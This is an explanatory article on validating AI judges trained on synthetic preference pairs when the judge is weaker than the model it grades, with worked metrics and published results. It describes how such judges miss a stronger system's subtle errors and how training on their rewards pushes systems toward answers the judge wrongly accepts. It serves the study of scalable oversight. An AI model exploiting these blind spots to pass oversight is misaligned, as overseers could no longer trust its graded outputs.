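# Validating AI judges trained on synthetic preferences when they are weaker than the systems they grade

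## What an AI judge is, and when it is weaker than the system it grades

An AI judge is a language model that grades another language model's outputs or picks the better of two. The model being graded is called the evaluated system. Developers use AI judges because models write far more than people have time to read. RAND, an American research organisation, found that in several cases it examined, an automated grader with a single rubric (a list of grading criteria) was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money.

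That comparison was with non-experts. It is harder to know whether an AI judge can stand in for a mathematician, a lawyer or a physician, and harder still when the system it grades is more capable than the judge. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of AI grading of human mathematical work, the use of AI judges took hold especially where strong models score weaker ones. Researchers call the reverse problem scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

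### What the judge reads and returns

A judge that compares answers takes the user's instruction, two responses, and an evaluation prompt that contains the rubric. It usually writes out some reasoning and then names a winner. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) use this set-up in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. The criteria tend to be general, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) lists correctness, relevance, coherence and instruction following as typical.

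A widely copied judge prompt comes from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat models. Lambert (2026) reproduces it in full in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It asks the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its judgement briefly, and then return a letter for the better answer or for a tie. To counter known faults, it also tells the model to disregard the order and length of the answers. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that strong models match human preferences more than 80% of the time, but tend to favour an answer because of its position or length, or because they wrote it. Matching people's preferences between chat answers is weak evidence that a model can judge a proof or a diagnosis, where an answer can read well and be wrong.

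The alternative is to score one answer at a time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) has its judge give each answer a whole number from 0 to 100, based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. *SCAN* (2025) cites earlier studies that found comparing two answers is usually more reliable than scoring one. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems require 45 comparisons per question, and fifty require 1,225.

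Another limit of comparison, more important here, is that it doesn't show whether either answer is good enough to use. A judge that must choose between two invalid proofs will still pick one, and its verdict won't show that both fail. To find out whether an answer is good enough, the judge has to score that answer alone or give it an accept/reject verdict. Whether it compares answers or grades one alone, the judge may also receive a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends this for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge.

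### What people use the verdicts for

The most visible use of AI judges is to rank systems. Wang and colleagues note that many popular leaderboards rely on one fixed AI judge. Governments have also taken an interest. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), which introduces guidance from an international network for AI measurement, notes that a language model often does the scoring in automated evaluations.

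A judge can also choose among candidate answers. In this method, called best-of-N, the system writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. If the judge scores every answer ten points too high, it still picks the same one, because the order doesn't change. But the same error would make an estimate of how often the system is right too high.

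Finally, developers can use the verdict as a training reward. They either train the system directly on the judge's scores or train it on a set of answers the judge has preferred and rejected. Lambert reports that many developers began using AI judges this way once the judges had proved useful for evaluation. This use is the most vulnerable to the judge's errors, because training pushes the system towards whatever the judge accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

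### Synthetic preferences and hard-to-verify tasks

Training a judge requires examples of good and bad verdicts. These usually come from people who read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Wang and colleagues want an alternative because human labels are expensive, especially when the labeller must be an expert, and become outdated as newer models surpass the ones whose answers were labelled.

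A synthetic preference is a pair of answers marked better and worse by construction or by a model, with no person involved. For example, a developer might have a model write a normal answer and then a deliberately spoiled one. The normal answer is probably better, so nobody has to read the pair to label it. Wang and colleagues say only that the rejected answer in their pairs is "likely of lower quality". Some labels may therefore be wrong, and a judge trained on a wrong label learns a wrong verdict.

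The method is most attractive for hard-to-verify tasks, where no answer key or mechanical check settles whether an output is good. A sum has an answer key, and a program can be run against tests. The three kinds of work below have neither, and each comes with an example of what a synthetic pair might look like.

- **Proof.** A student asks for a proof of a known theorem. There is no final number to compare with a key, since everyone knows the conclusion in advance, and the fault may sit in one line of forty. For a synthetic pair, a developer takes a sound proof and deletes the step that justifies swapping a limit and an integral.
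- **Contract drafting.** A buyer wants a clause that caps the seller's liability except in cases of fraud. Nobody can run the clause to see if it works, and a court may not test it for years, if ever. The worse version of the pair leaves out the exception for fraud.
- **Diagnosis.** A physician describes a patient with chest pain who has just come off a long flight, and asks what to rule out first. The true cause may emerge weeks later or never, and a sensible list can be sensible even if the cause turns out to be something rare. For the worse answer, a model responds to the same case without the flight, and so passes over a blood clot in the lung.

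"Hard to verify" is broader here than some related terms. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Its crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and in the worst cases human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

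A proof written in ordinary prose is still hard to verify in the sense used here, because only a competent reader can settle whether it holds until somebody translates it into a formal language that a computer can check. But two mathematicians who read it carefully should reach the same verdict, so their grade is a firm standard for testing a judge. Lawyers' grades are a less firm standard, because two lawyers may disagree over a clause and both have good reasons.

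### Three ways to be weaker

A weaker judge is worse than the system it grades at the task itself, such as proving, drafting or diagnosing. It may grade that task well or badly. This definition covers several situations that call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the judge is weaker on average. Suppose that out of 100 problems, the judge can solve 60 and the evaluated system can solve 80. These averages don't show how many of the 20 problems the system fails the judge can solve, which is what matters most for grading. It could be all 20 or none. If the judge can solve all 20, it could catch every error by working out the answers itself, but if it can solve none, it has no correct solution of its own to compare with the wrong answers.

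A judge's ability is also worth checking on each item, because a judge that beats the evaluated system overall may still be unable to solve a particular problem. It must then find the fault by reading the answer, as an editor might notice that a chapter contradicts itself without being able to write the book.

A judge may also be as capable as the system it grades but have less information. The two can even be the same model, with the evaluated system able to search the web, run code or read the case file while the judge sees only the finished answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. A judge that sees the conclusion without the records is poorly placed to grade it. A better model would not fix this, but access to the records or a reference answer might.

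A weaker judge can still be useful, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one, though how much easier depends on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well a second model's disagreement with an answer flags errors, and whether it helps if the second model is more capable than the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the gap in capability made no detectable difference (a correlation of 0.12), and models of the same size from different families did best. On TriviaQA, where the model must recall an answer without being given options, a more capable second model helped (a correlation of 0.63). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, there was no significant trend.

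These results are evidence against the assumption that a checker must always be the stronger model. They are only weak evidence about proofs and contracts, though, because all three benchmarks have answer keys and the signal was a measure of disagreement between models, not a written verdict. The 80% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found does not supply the missing evidence either, because it came from capable judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* cautions that such studies do not establish whether smaller models are as reliable.

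### Why judges fall behind

A team that validates a judge has to keep the judge's model and prompt fixed. The team uses expert grades to check that one combination, and if it switches to a newer model, it can no longer assume that the old results hold. Meanwhile, the systems being graded keep improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that 17 models in turn held the top score between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, compared with the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has already matched that score, according to the commentator Zvi in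 *AI #195*.

The seven-week figure somewhat overstates how quickly a judge goes out of date. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even when it falls within the margin of error, and a general index may not show which model drafts better contracts. Still, a team that builds its judge on the best model available and then spends three months gathering expert grades should expect a better model to exist by the time it finishes.

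Teams that train their own judge often start with a weaker model, because most need one with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and adjust. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap is 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A laboratory that trains a judge from its own leading model avoids this lag, at least until it releases a stronger one.

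### Measuring a judge on 100 graded answers

Testing a judge means comparing its verdicts with expert grades, which are the verdicts of qualified people on the same answers. Suppose an evaluated system has answered 100 questions, and experts find 60 answers correct and 40 wrong. The AI judge then grades the same answers.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find the answer correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
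| Experts find the answer wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 90%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 20 out of 40, or 50%.

Validating a judge requires both its true positive rate (TPR) and its true negative rate (TNR), because a judge that accepted every answer would have a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatic checks on the work of AI agents, adds that neither rate can be inferred from leaderboard scores. Both need testing on answers whose correctness is known independently, including some that are almost correct.

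Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. Here that is 54 plus 20, or 74%, only 14 points above the 60% that a judge would reach by accepting every answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement beyond what chance would give, where 0 means chance level, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means worse than chance. If the judge handed out its 74 acceptances and 26 rejections at random, it would agree with the experts on an acceptance 0.74 × 0.60 = 44.4% of the time and on a rejection 0.26 × 0.40 = 10.4% of the time, which makes 54.8% in all. Kappa is the agreement achieved above that level, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

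kappa = (0.74 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) = 0.42

The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of 0.

Judge bias is the judge's average score minus the experts' average score for one evaluated system. The judge scores the system at 74% correct and the experts score it at 60%, so the bias is +14 points. This use of "bias" is narrower than in "position bias", where the word refers to a cause of error. The judge wrongly accepted 20 answers and wrongly rejected 6, and the bias is the difference between the two. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still have zero bias, if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out.

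TPR and TNR apply to verdicts on single answers. For a judge that compares two answers, the measures are agreement and kappa, calculated against the expert's choice instead of the expert's grade.

All of these figures depend on both the judge and the system it evaluates. Suppose a better system gets 90 of the 100 questions right. In the middle column below, the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. In the last column, the better system's errors are subtler, and the judge catches only 2 of the 10.

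| | First system | Better system, judge as before | Better system, subtler errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| TPR | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| TNR | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Raw agreement | 74% | 86% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Judge bias | +14 points | −4 points | −1 point |

The judge in the last column is much worse at detecting wrong answers than it was with the first system, even though its raw agreement and bias look better. The sample has only ten wrong answers, so a team that reported agreement alone would be unlikely to discover the decline.

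## How a judge is trained without human labels

Developers were using language models in place of human raters before anyone trained a judge on synthetic preferences. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model reads two answers and picks the better one, and those choices are used to train another model. In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model writes answers, grades them and learns from its own grades. Both methods avoid the cost of human labels.

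In both methods a model assigns the labels, so a model that grades badly also produces bad labels. Wang and colleagues at Meta developed the Self-Taught Evaluator in 2024, which avoids this problem by fixing the label before any judge sees the pair. They generate one answer to be worse, then train the judge to identify it.

### The recipe, followed with one pair

The procedure below is theirs, and the example is invented.

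1. Choose the instructions. Wang and colleagues started from WildChat, a collection of requests that people had typed to a chatbot. An existing model, Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct, sorted the requests by type, and the team kept 20,582 from the reasoning category, expecting these to be hard. Suppose that one of them asks for a proof that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous.
2. Write a normal answer. Mixtral responds as it would to any user, with a proof about the sum. This becomes the better answer.
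3. Write the worse answer. Mixtral changes the instruction into one that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical", and then answers the changed version as well as it can. Here it might ask itself about the product of two continuous functions and write a good proof of that.
4. Sample judgments. A model acting as judge reads the original instruction and both proofs, in random order, and writes 15 separate judgments, each with its reasoning and a verdict. Say that 11 pick the proof about the sum, and 4 pick the proof about the product because it is more detailed.
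5. Keep one. The team picks one of the 11 at random for the training set. If all 15 had chosen the product, the team would have thrown the item away.
6. Fine-tune and repeat. Fine-tuning adjusts Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the future judge, so that it becomes more likely to write judgments like those in the training set. The improved judge grades the pairs again, and the team fine-tunes the original Llama model afresh on the new judgments. They went through five rounds. Mixtral wrote the judgments for the first round, and the Llama judge wrote them from then on.

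Wang and colleagues got bad answers by changing the instruction given to the model. They also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer, but the resulting judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.8 for the judge trained with changed instructions.

### Results of the first version

RewardBench consists of questions with two answers each, one already marked as better. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's scores before and after training still show what the training changed, though few teams would pick this 2024 model as a judge today. Wang and colleagues also trained the same model on HelpSteer2, a set of answers scored by people, so the two kinds of training data can be compared directly.

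| RewardBench category | Before training | Synthetic pairs, five rounds | Human labels, one round | Human labels, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 94.1 |
| Harder chat | 58.9 | 84.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 85.1 |

The synthetic pairs beat human labels overall because of their results on harder chat. They raised the reasoning score by only 2.5 points, even though every training instruction came from the reasoning category. One round of training on human labels raised it by 8.2. With more rounds on synthetic pairs, the score peaked at 83.9 after the third and then fell. The reasoning row is the most relevant in the table for anyone who wants a judge of proofs or diagnoses, and it favours human labels.

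Training also raised agreement with people by less than it raised the overall score. On MT-Bench, the chat test described earlier, agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The untrained model was already close to GPT-4's 79.1%, and no judge could get close to 100% because people disagree with one another about chat answers. Agreement with HelpSteer2's own human scores rose more, from 65.5% to 71.0%.

The judge also favored the answer shown second, even though the team had shuffled the order of answers in training. On RewardBench, it scored 91.1 when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when the better answer always came first.

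### From copying judgments to rewarding verdicts

Fine-tuning on selected judgments trains a model to imitate them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that a judgment blaming the first answer for logical errors can be correct for one pair, while the same judgment blaming the second answer can be correct for another. A model that imitates both may learn the wording they share without learning which one applies.

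One remedy is to train the model on wrong judgments alongside right ones. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a judge called EvalPlanner, which writes a grading plan from the instruction alone, applies the plan to two answers, and then gives a verdict. For each item, the team sampled five plans and carried out each one eight times, four in each order of the answers, for a total of 40 judgments. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the right judgment in a pair more probable relative to the wrong one. In a smaller experiment, training on right judgments alone raised the RewardBench score from 84.0 to 86.8, and adding the wrong ones raised it to 90.5. The full version reached 93.9.

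J1 (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also drops the collection of example judgments. It uses the same 22,000 synthetic pairs as EvalPlanner. About 17,000 come from WildChat prompts with changed instructions. The other 5,000 or so come from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where the better answer reaches the correct final result and the worse one does not.

Reinforcement learning then trains the judge. The judge writes five judgments of a pair of responses, and each earns 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm compares each reward with the average of the five. If three are right, the average is 0.6, so the right judgments are 0.4 above it and the wrong ones 0.6 below. After rescaling these differences, the algorithm makes the right judgments more probable and the wrong ones less so. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the judge learned to set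 out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses without being told how to reason.

To reduce the effect of position, each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch. In the 8-billion-parameter version of J1, a stricter reward, given only if the judge is right in both orders, cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% on one test. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained without the stricter reward, still changed its verdict on about a fifth of pairs.

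The table compares that larger version with the model it started from, EvalPlanner, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that was not specially trained as a judge. On FollowBenchEval and JudgeBench, a judge gets credit only if it is right in both orders, so random guessing would score 25.

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B before training | EvalPlanner | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
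| RM-Bench (subtle changes in content, distracting style) | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| FollowBenchEval (instructions with several constraints) | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| PPE Correctness (questions with checkable answers) | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| PPE Preference (people's choices between chat answers) | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| JudgeBench (hard questions, both answers by GPT-4o) | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

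J1 scores much higher than its starting model in every row except the one for people's choices, where it gains 0.4 points. The small version gained more there, from 56.4 to 60.3, perhaps because it started lower. DeepSeek-R1, a more capable general model, beats J1 in every row except RewardBench, even though J1 was trained to judge. J1's lead on RewardBench may be inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of J1 to keep.

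JudgeBench is the closest of these tests to the situation of a weaker judge, because a stronger model wrote the answers. The first recipe, the Self-Taught Evaluator, did badly on it. Saha and colleagues report a score of 48.3, compared with 50.3 for Llama-3.1-70B without that training. Later methods help. J1 gained a substantial 11 points over its starting model but still failed on 40% of the pairs.

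Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a version of J1 that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. Training rewards it for giving the better answer the higher score. Scoring answers separately makes it more consistent, because their order can't affect the scores. But the reward is the same for scores of 9 and 8 as for scores of 3 and 2, so nothing in the training ties an 8 to an answer that is good enough to use. A team that wants accept/reject verdicts would have to find the right cut-off by comparing the scores with expert grades.

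### The judges of 2026

Rewarding the final verdict has since become the dominant way to train judges, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). The paper criticises this method for giving equal credit to every word of a judgment, so a sentence that identifies an error gets no more credit than one that introduces the topic. It also objects that the reward ignores written explanations of why one answer is better, even when the training data includes them.

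It is hard to tell how much the newer judges improve on J1. *JudgePanel* (2026), which describes one of them, notes that J1's developers have released neither its code nor the trained model, so other teams can't simply run it on their own tests.

The 2026 judges differ most in where their labels come from. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gets them from gpt-oss-120b, a larger model used as the "gold-standard judge" in a controlled experiment. This is AI feedback again, and a judge trained on it learns the larger model's mistakes along with its good verdicts. *JURIST* (2026) gets labels for code by running the candidate programs against tests. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) corrupts the endings of ordinary texts and trains a judge to prefer the endings that fit. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly only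 45% to 56% of the time, depending on the kind of text. The models tested tended to favour endings that felt complete over endings that made sense in context, and training helped correct this.

Synthetic pairs work well in cases like that last result, where the developers knew of a specific fault, could produce it on demand, and trained the judge to detect it. They are less reliable for faults that nobody thought to produce.

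### What the labels contain

In the invented pair, every line of the proof about the product may be correct. The judge can pick the intended winner by reading the statement each proof is meant to establish, without checking any steps. This gives it practice at noticing when an answer addresses the wrong question, which is useful but is a different skill from finding the one unjustified step in a proof of the right theorem.

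The better answer may still be flawed. For example, Mixtral's proof about the sum wins even if it has a gap. Sometimes neither answer is worse. Wang and colleagues illustrate their training data with a question about the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers give 35% by the same calculation, in almost the same words. The judge gives both full marks on four of five criteria, finds a small difference in wording on the fifth, and declares a winner. Training on such an example teaches a judge to justify a preference that has no basis.

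Planting errors directly produces only errors that the model or its developers knew how to make. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train judges of answers about images, by having a model alter details in a description. In the published example, a busy downtown of glass skyscrapers in the afternoon becomes a quiet suburb of brick colonial buildings by moonlight. The team wanted substantial differences, and a judge that uses the image at all should spot these. Planted errors can be much smaller, such as a missing exception in a contract, but the same limit applies.

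A judge may also fail to improve at skills that its training pairs leave out. Lin and colleagues planted no harmful or biased content in their pairs, and their judge's safety score barely moved, from 0.317 to 0.329. But the Self-Taught Evaluator improved by 22 points on safety after training only on reasoning requests, so a developer can't assume either way whether a skill will transfer.

### What the filter removes

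Wang and colleagues discard a pair if none of the 15 judgments picks the intended winner, and Saha and colleagues have a similar rule. To see which pairs this removes, suppose the judge picks the intended winner with probability p each time, independently. The chance that the pair survives is

1 − (1 − p)^15

If the judge is guessing, each attempt has a 50% chance of reaching the right verdict, and the pair is almost certain to survive the filter. If that chance is 5%, the pair survives 54% of the time, and if it is 1%, only 14%. The filter therefore mostly keeps pairs on which the judge is guessing, each with a line of reasoning that reached the right verdict by luck. It removes the pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong, which it most needs to learn from.

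Lin and colleagues guard against lucky guesses by keeping a pair only if the judge chooses correctly with the two answers in either order. This filter kept only 19% of the data at first and 43% by the fourth round, an increase that means the judge was getting more pairs right. However, the filter doesn't ensure sound reasoning. In one of their examples, the judge picks the right answer mainly for its style and misses the transcription error in the other.

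J1 has no such filter, but the effect is similar. If all five judgments of a pair are wrong, they all get a reward of 0. None is above average, so the algorithm has no judgment to favour and learns nothing about which answer is better.

Some methods still use the hard pairs. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to judge labelled pairs and set aside those it got wrong or judged inconsistently for a second stage of training. Their judge scored 87.7 on RewardBench after the first stage and 92.7 after the second. Some of that gain may come from the second stage's different training method. The judge also still had to get each hard pair right at least once to supply an example. When the samples all favour the same answer, Ye and colleagues avoid this requirement by telling the model which answer is better and asking it to write a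 judgment that agrees.

Both teams could rely on outside labels, many of them from people. The same techniques are riskier with synthetic labels, because when a judge rejects the intended winner all 15 times, either the judge or the label may be wrong. The filter removes the pair in both cases, so it also keeps some bad labels out of the training data. A team that puts the hard pairs back in needs another way to tell them from the mislabeled ones.

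### How much human input remains

The Self-Taught Evaluator's training pairs have no human preference labels, but they still depend on human input. People wrote the WildChat requests and the grading prompt. The starting model also had to be reasonably aligned with human preferences already, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because its first judgments had to be good enough to learn from.

EvalPlanner and J1 also depend on people for the answer keys to MATH. The smaller EvalPlanner experiment reached 90.5 on RewardBench using only 2,500 mathematics questions and no chat requests. Hard-to-verify tasks have no such key. Even in mathematics, a key covers only the final result, so a solution that reaches the right number by a faulty argument counts as the better answer.

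Lin and colleagues found that an answer key may not be needed for questions with short answers. They sampled 16 answers from the model, treated the most common one as correct, and paired it with a different one. Judges trained on these pairs did better on two sets of tests than judges trained on pairs from the real answer key, by 8.6% and 9.5% on average. This was partly because more of the majority-vote pairs survived the filter, but some advantage remained when the training sets were the same size. The result is encouraging for tasks without a key, but the majority can be wrong, and Lin and colleagues say this is most likely where the model struggles. Voting also needs answers short enough to match, whereas 16 proofs of the same theorem will all have the same conclusion but may all differ in their steps.

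### Why teams use the method anyway

For general use, judges trained on synthetic pairs compare well with judges trained on human labels. Wang and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same starting model and procedure for both, and the synthetic pairs scored slightly higher, at 88.3 to 87.0. Human labels can do better with a different kind of judge. A model that outputs only a score, trained on the same HelpSteer2 data, reached 88.8, but the synthetic pairs came close without anyone having read them. Combining the two sources added little. After one round, the best mixture scored 85.8, against 85.6 for human labels alone.

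EvalPlanner scored higher on RewardBench with 22,000 training pairs than rival judges did with 80,000 and 680,000 pairs, which Saha and colleagues say came mostly from human annotation. The rivals used other training methods, so the pairs don't explain the whole difference. But EvalPlanner's approach still saves on human annotation, so a team with a small budget for experts can spend it on testing the judge instead of training it.

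Synthetic pairs are also easier than human labels to keep up to date. A developer can generate new pairs whenever a better model appears. The developer could also have the evaluated system write them, so that the judge trains on the kind of answer it will grade. But if the judge is weaker than that system, it will be consistently wrong about some of the new pairs, and the filter will remove many of them.

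## Why a weaker judge misses a stronger system's errors

In the invented example of 100 graded answers, a judge's TNR fell from 50% to 20% when a better system made subtler errors. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured real drops like this, some of them larger, in *Variation in Verification*. They had each of 15 models solve problems and grade the solutions of all 15, then compared the grades with known answers.

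Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge, and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. Its share of correct attempts measured how well it could solve the problem, and the average share across models measured how easy the problem was. The judge graded a sample of eight of each model's solutions to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible. It saw the problem and one solution at a time, wrote out its reasoning, and accepted or rejected the solution.

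These problems have answer keys, so the team could count the judges' mistakes. The judges never saw the keys, which put them in much the same position as a judge of hard-to-verify work such as proofs or contracts.

### Stronger systems make errors that are harder to see

TNR fell as the solver became more capable, in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. When Qwen2.5-72B graded mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The judge is far more capable than the Llama model but weaker than Qwen3-32B, at least on one group of hard problems where it solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%. TPR changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and coming close to 100% for the strongest solvers.

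Zhou and colleagues calculated TNR only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, using one wrong solution per model for each problem. Since every model was compared on the same problems, the fall in TNR cannot be explained by strong models failing only on hard problems.

One explanation is that strong models make coherent errors. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason correctly from there, while a weak one contradicts itself or makes arithmetic mistakes. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 3x by x gives x = 3, which satisfies the equation but misses the solution x = 0. Nothing in the written solution shows that x = 0 is missing, so a judge that only looks for faulty lines will probably accept the answer.

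To test this explanation, the team had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers. It found such faults in a smaller share of the more capable solvers' wrong solutions. This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also an AI judge and may have overlooked more faults in the strong models' solutions for the same reason the other judges did.

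A low TNR matters a great deal if the judge is used to filter answers. Suppose a weak system gets 50 of 100 answers right and a strong one gets 80, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct answers from each. The table applies the two measured TNRs to this example.

| | Weak system, TNR 68% | Strong system, TNR 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before filtering | 50% | 20% |
| Correct answers accepted | 47.5 | 76 |
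| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 16.6 |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 25% | 18% |

The judge halves the weak system's error rate but barely changes the strong system's. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used GPT-4o as a filter. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy trailed Gemma2-27B's by 10.3 percentage points before filtering and by 2.5 afterwards. Filtering helped weak and mid-level solvers most, and never raised the strongest solvers' accuracy by more than about 10 points.

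### Judges reject answers that differ from their own

The difficulty of a problem mainly affected TPR. Judges accepted fewer correct solutions as problems became harder, while TNR showed no consistent trend.

The likely reason is that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is grading. If its own answer is wrong, it rejects a correct solution for disagreeing. Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts for this using GPT-4.1-mini, which was given the correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, which leaves about 61% that this doesn't explain.

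This habit can make a judge worse than guessing. On hard reasoning problems, some with three options, judges' balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) fell below the 50% expected from guessing. If a judge always picks one of the two wrong options on three-option problems and accepts only answers that match its own, it rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is zero. When the evaluated system is also wrong, it picks the same option as the judge about half the time, and the judge accepts the wrong answer. The judge's TNR is therefore about 50%, and its balanced accuracy is about 25%.

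Wrongful rejections of this sort happen on problems that the system can solve and the judge can't. The stronger system's advantage lies in those problems, so a judge that only compares answers could hide much of it. In the experiment, TPR still rose slightly with the solver's ability, so this effect didn't outweigh the others.

### A more capable judge helps little on hard problems

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better graders on average, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship looked different when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

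On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems also graded better, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy in grading levelled off at around 65%, and on the other hard problems it hardly rose at all. In the group of problems where Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, both graded with a balanced accuracy of about 70%.

GPT-4o was likewise only slightly more useful as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the problems were very hard or the solver was strong. Switching to a somewhat better judge may therefore help least in these cases, where a team most needs help. The results don't rule out that a much better judge would succeed, because none of the 15 models could reliably solve the hard problems.

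A judge that can solve a problem can still fail to notice where someone else's solution goes wrong. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench*, the benchmark on which J1 failed 40% of pairs. They reasoned that a model which sometimes gets a question right and sometimes wrong will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They asked GPT-4o the same hard questions several times and discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong. From the rest they made 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

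Because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. The errors are also plausible. One question is about the capacity of a noisy communication channel with a limit on its output power. The output contains both signal and noise, so the correct answer subtracts the noise power from the limit to get the signal power, which gives a capacity of 0.5 bits. The wrong answer treats the whole output as signal, which gives 0.7925 bits. Both use the same formula, so a judge that doesn't know what the limit covers has little basis for choosing between them.

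Tan and colleagues report that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. The test is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because it uses questions on which that model was inconsistent, but it fairly represents a judge facing questions at the edge of its own ability.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared judges on questions they could and couldn't answer themselves. According to Zhou and colleagues, it found that judges' performance differed significantly between the two. Its published data include business questions, such as how three methods of reporting ownership in another company differ, with a label on each model's answer. These questions are closer to professional work than competition mathematics is, and the finding is consistent with the evidence from mathematics.

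### Errors that the judge shares

A judge is most likely to miss an error that it would have made itself. The best-known sign of this is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers. Self-preference can be justified, because a capable model's answers are often better.

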